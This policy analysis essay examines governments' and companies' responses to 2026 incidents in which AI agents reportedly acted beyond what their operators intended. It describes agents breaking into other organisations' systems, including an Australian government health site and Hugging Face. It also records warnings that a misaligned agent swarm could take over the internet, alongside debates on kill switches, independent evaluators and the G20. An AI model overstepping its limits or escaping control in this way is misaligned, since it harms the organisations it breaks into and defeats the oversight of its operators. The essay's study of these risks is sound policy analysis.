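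The authors expected political attention to AI to change within 24 months, but it took only about four. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted beyond what their operators intended and in some cases broken into other organisations' computer systems.

The incidents had some features of a focusing event. They were highly visible, and politicians were still reacting months later. But the known harm was small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics site, but his government said that no personal information had been accessed (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Such events were also not rare. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one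 account that put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. He describes a "whirlwind" of lawsuits, investigations, bills and task forces, and warns that much of it may be churn.

By 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives had introduced a "kill switch" bill, which Baeza Garcia linked directly to the OpenAI disclosure in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model took dangerous actions that its developer had not expected, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported, relaying Reuters, in *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026). Another bipartisan bill would require independent safety audits of developers of the most powerful models. The "kill switch" bill resembles the shutdown tools and emergency powers that the four authors had recommended in March, but they had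 not called for compulsory audits of models.

Congress was slower to agree on a law. By mid-September the technology industry was urgently warning about the dangers of AI, while ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers, although senators of both parties were negotiating and OpenAI supported the talks. The authors had expected companies to resist costly rules, which does not fit these events very well. Some company leaders were asking for regulation, and the politicians held back.

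President Trump chose a voluntary approach. At the end of September, the heads of six big technology companies signed an accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of models. *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that he then set up a group of officials under the director of national intelligence, partly to keep the United States in the lead. The group adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Leading Democrats were still demanding new restrictions in late November, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

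Britain moved further towards binding rules. On 7 September its AI minister told Parliament about the incidents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*), and on 12 October he announced plans for responding to them. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and a government department would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government also planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. It tabled an amendment a week later, with the details to follow in secondary legislation. This supports the authors' point about existing channels, because the government could use a bill and two expert bodies it already had.

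The British institute's experience was less encouraging for their plan to give such bodies more authority. The Trump administration had at one point blocked testers outside the United States from the most advanced models. The institute has since resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but an authority that loses access when a foreign government objects is unreliable in a crisis. One of the summer's incidents also involved agents that the institute was testing, so although it reported honestly on what went wrong, it was not a neutral investigator.

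Framing also worked against an international response. In *Going rogue*, Ahmed (2026) objected that talk of AI models "going rogue" or "escaping" makes them sound like people and lets the companies avoid responsibility. American state prosecutors held OpenAI responsible. Fifteen state attorneys general told it in August to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. This is reasonable, but it treats the problem as one firm's misconduct under one country's law. The authors had warned that a crisis is unlikely to lead to cooperation when people can blame specific actors.

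International cooperation is the main test of their theory, and the US and British governments did little to support it. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Britain proposed that information covered by its cyber bill be shared internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). That limit suits the authors' plan for teams of allied experts but leaves out China.

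The authors could fairly reply that these incidents did not meet the conditions they had set out in March for a productive crisis, because the harm was small and uneven and the companies were easy to blame. They would therefore have predicted the weak joint response from Washington and Beijing. Their larger claim, that a severe and widely shared crisis would bring the two together, remains untested.

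## Comments on American AI power and loss of control

American resistance to global AI rules was official policy well before the incidents of 2026. On 23 July 2025, President Trump launched an AI Action Plan at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". Six days later, Chatham House published a commentary, *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). It discusses the kind of dependence on technology companies that Krasodomski hoped public AI would reduce, though it is not evidence of his own opinion.

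### Buying the full stack

The plan's three pillars are to cut regulation that might slow American developers, to build data centres, power supplies and chip factories at home, and to export American AI while countering China abroad. The Chatham House commentary is mainly about the exports. The US government wants groups of companies to sell "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and technical standards, and would help to arrange the deals.

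A country that buys only American chips can change its AI model later. If it buys the whole stack, then its applications, staff training and technical standards all fit one group of suppliers, and replacing one part may mean replacing the others. The commentary compares this to the long dominance of Microsoft Office, and of Google and Meta in digital advertising. The administration stated its aim openly in *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the plan would ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology".

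Few countries could build their own stack. According to the commentary, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects might together provide 2 percent of global computing supply when they open in 2027. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly, but the gap is clearly very large.

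The plan's support for open models, whose weights anyone can download, was more surprising. The commentary says American companies had kept their models closed while Chinese companies gave away Qwen and DeepSeek. This is too sweeping, because Meta had been releasing its Llama models since 2023. But researchers and companies in many countries did rely on the Chinese models, and the US government wanted them to use American ones instead.

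The commentary described open models as an opportunity for Britain. A British company that has a model's weights can adapt the model, run it on its own servers and keep using it if the developer raises its prices. Using an American open model is also unlikely to annoy Washington. The commentary therefore suggested that middle powers build on open models to gain a place in the AI industry, but predicted that many would give in and sign deals with the big American providers.

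In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Foreign customers can lose access to a closed model overnight through a decision they have no say in, but if they had downloaded the weights, they could keep running it. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, which is a problem for the shutdown powers that Krasodomski and his co-authors recommended in March 2026. Open models reduce a country's dependence on a particular company more than its dependence on the United States, because their users still need chips, most of them American designs, and new versions that the developer may decide not to release.

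Defenders of the plan could reply that allies had fared worse when the United States did not treat them as customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Biden administration had proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power in January 2025, and that allies and partners objected. Trump scrapped those rules and promoted exports instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan a "giant leap in the right direction". A government that had feared limits on its chip purchases had good reason to prefer an administration eager to sell, but it could still be locked in after buying.

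The plan called for partners for only one purpose, keeping advanced chips away from China. It did not call for global collaboration on AI safety. The commentary cited a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened export controls, and said Washington needed its allies' help to enforce them.

Opening the Chatham House event in October 2025, Krasodomski described a "frenzy" around AI in Britain after Trump's state visit, with multi-billion-dollar investments and new data centres. He did not say whether he thought the deals were good for the country.

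### Anthropic's warning

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). A few days later, in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) discussed a warning from Anthropic that was almost certainly this essay. He argued that people should take the warning seriously, but that it should not become a pretext for entrenching American AI laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

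Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The damage was small, but he thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) might be able to take over the entire internet.

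He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
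2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The plan needs so much coordination because slowing down is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios noted. Two competing companies would both be safer if both slowed down. But if one slows, the other can win its customers by carrying on. If one carries on, the other loses business by slowing and makes the world only a little safer. Each therefore has a reason to carry on, whether or not its rival slows. Evaluators help by revealing who has broken an agreement, but someone still has to punish the offender.

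Anthropic's chief executive is not a neutral source for the warning, because the company sells AI and benefits when people think its products are powerful. But some of those raising the alarm were leaving the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned days before the essay and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, a member of an Anthropic safety team, also resigned, saying that safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race, according to Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, as City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported.

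Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and Amodei's timetable is a forecast that assumes capability will improve rapidly and behaviour will not keep pace. The summer's incidents are stronger evidence that the problem is real, but they do not show how soon it could cause a catastrophe.

Many others shared Krasodomski's concern about entrenchment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that governments require banks to have supervisors, whose power comes from the threat of large fines. He expected that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the engineers beside them would soon apply for jobs at the company. He thought the arrangement would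 look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But not all of his proposals would protect the leading companies. Large companies can afford outside evaluation more easily than small ones, but a general speed limit could give rivals a chance to catch up as the leaders slow down. It would entrench the leaders only if it also applied to the companies behind them, or if those companies couldn't get enough chips.

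Amodei called on the American government to ban sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry rebuked him within two days. Its reaction supports Krasodomski's second concern, since the third step of Amodei's plan needs the cooperation of the Chinese government, which his chip policy is designed to hold back.

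Supporters of the chip policy would say that Krasodomski was wrong to separate denying chips to China from slowing AI development, because the first may make the second acceptable in Washington. A country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to work on safety, while one that is only just ahead cannot. This is a serious argument, but it depends on whether the controls work and whether China would refuse to cooperate even without them. The smuggling in 2025 suggests that chips are still getting through. If the controls narrow China's options without stopping it, the harm to cooperation may outweigh the time gained.

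Other reactions divided partly along commercial lines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Karpf had complained that the industry wanted to regulate itself. A law would partly address that complaint, although he also objected to AI companies shaping the rules.

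### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI and that this would be central to the presidency. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

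Krasodomski supported using the presidency in this way. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), he argued that Britain could lead in securing global guardrails against loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Britain would need the United States and China on board, he added. This position is more hopeful than that of the March paper, which described binding agreement as close to impossible without a crisis. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary. The March paper had already suggested that middle powers offer rivals a neutral place to meet.

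The country that holds the G20 presidency chairs the group's meetings for a year, chooses its priorities and leads the drafting of the leaders' declaration. The presidency has no power to pass laws, and the declaration is not binding. In 2019 the members, including the United States and China, endorsed AI principles, but these did not stop the race that Amodei described. The G20 has achieved more when it could hand the work to a body with its own staff, as it did with the Financial Stability Board after the financial crisis, but there is no equivalent body for AI.

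Chan and Alden, two researchers at the London School of Economics, hoped a declaration at the 2025 Johannesburg summit would show that the G20 could make meaningful progress on AI governance. The United States boycotted the summit, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could end up with a similar declaration in 2027, but guardrails that leave out the country with the leading AI companies would do little to prevent loss of control.

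Washington's position is not promising. The White House has a voluntary system that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but as of September there was no mandatory national framework, according to Axios. The Action Plan accused the UN, the OECD and the G7 of promoting burdensome regulation, and Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Beijing is also cautious, because it objects to the chip restrictions and does not want foreigners inspecting its models.

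Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of the Manchester Compact for the US and Chinese governments to accept, because a country can describe what went wrong without handing over a model. Each could also sign a general promise to keep humans in control, since it would be hard to prove that either had broken it. Independent safety checks would do the most to prevent loss of control, but both governments are most likely to refuse them.

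Britain's record also weakens its bargaining position. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government wanted to lead on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

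Waiting gives Washington and Beijing an effective veto over British legislation. It has some logic, because a British law could not stop a company from losing control of a model in California or Hangzhou, and developers might respond to strict rules by withholding their products from Britain. But Parliament could require incident reports and independent checks for models sold in Britain without either government's approval. Burnham would then be asking other governments to adopt rules that Britain had already tried.
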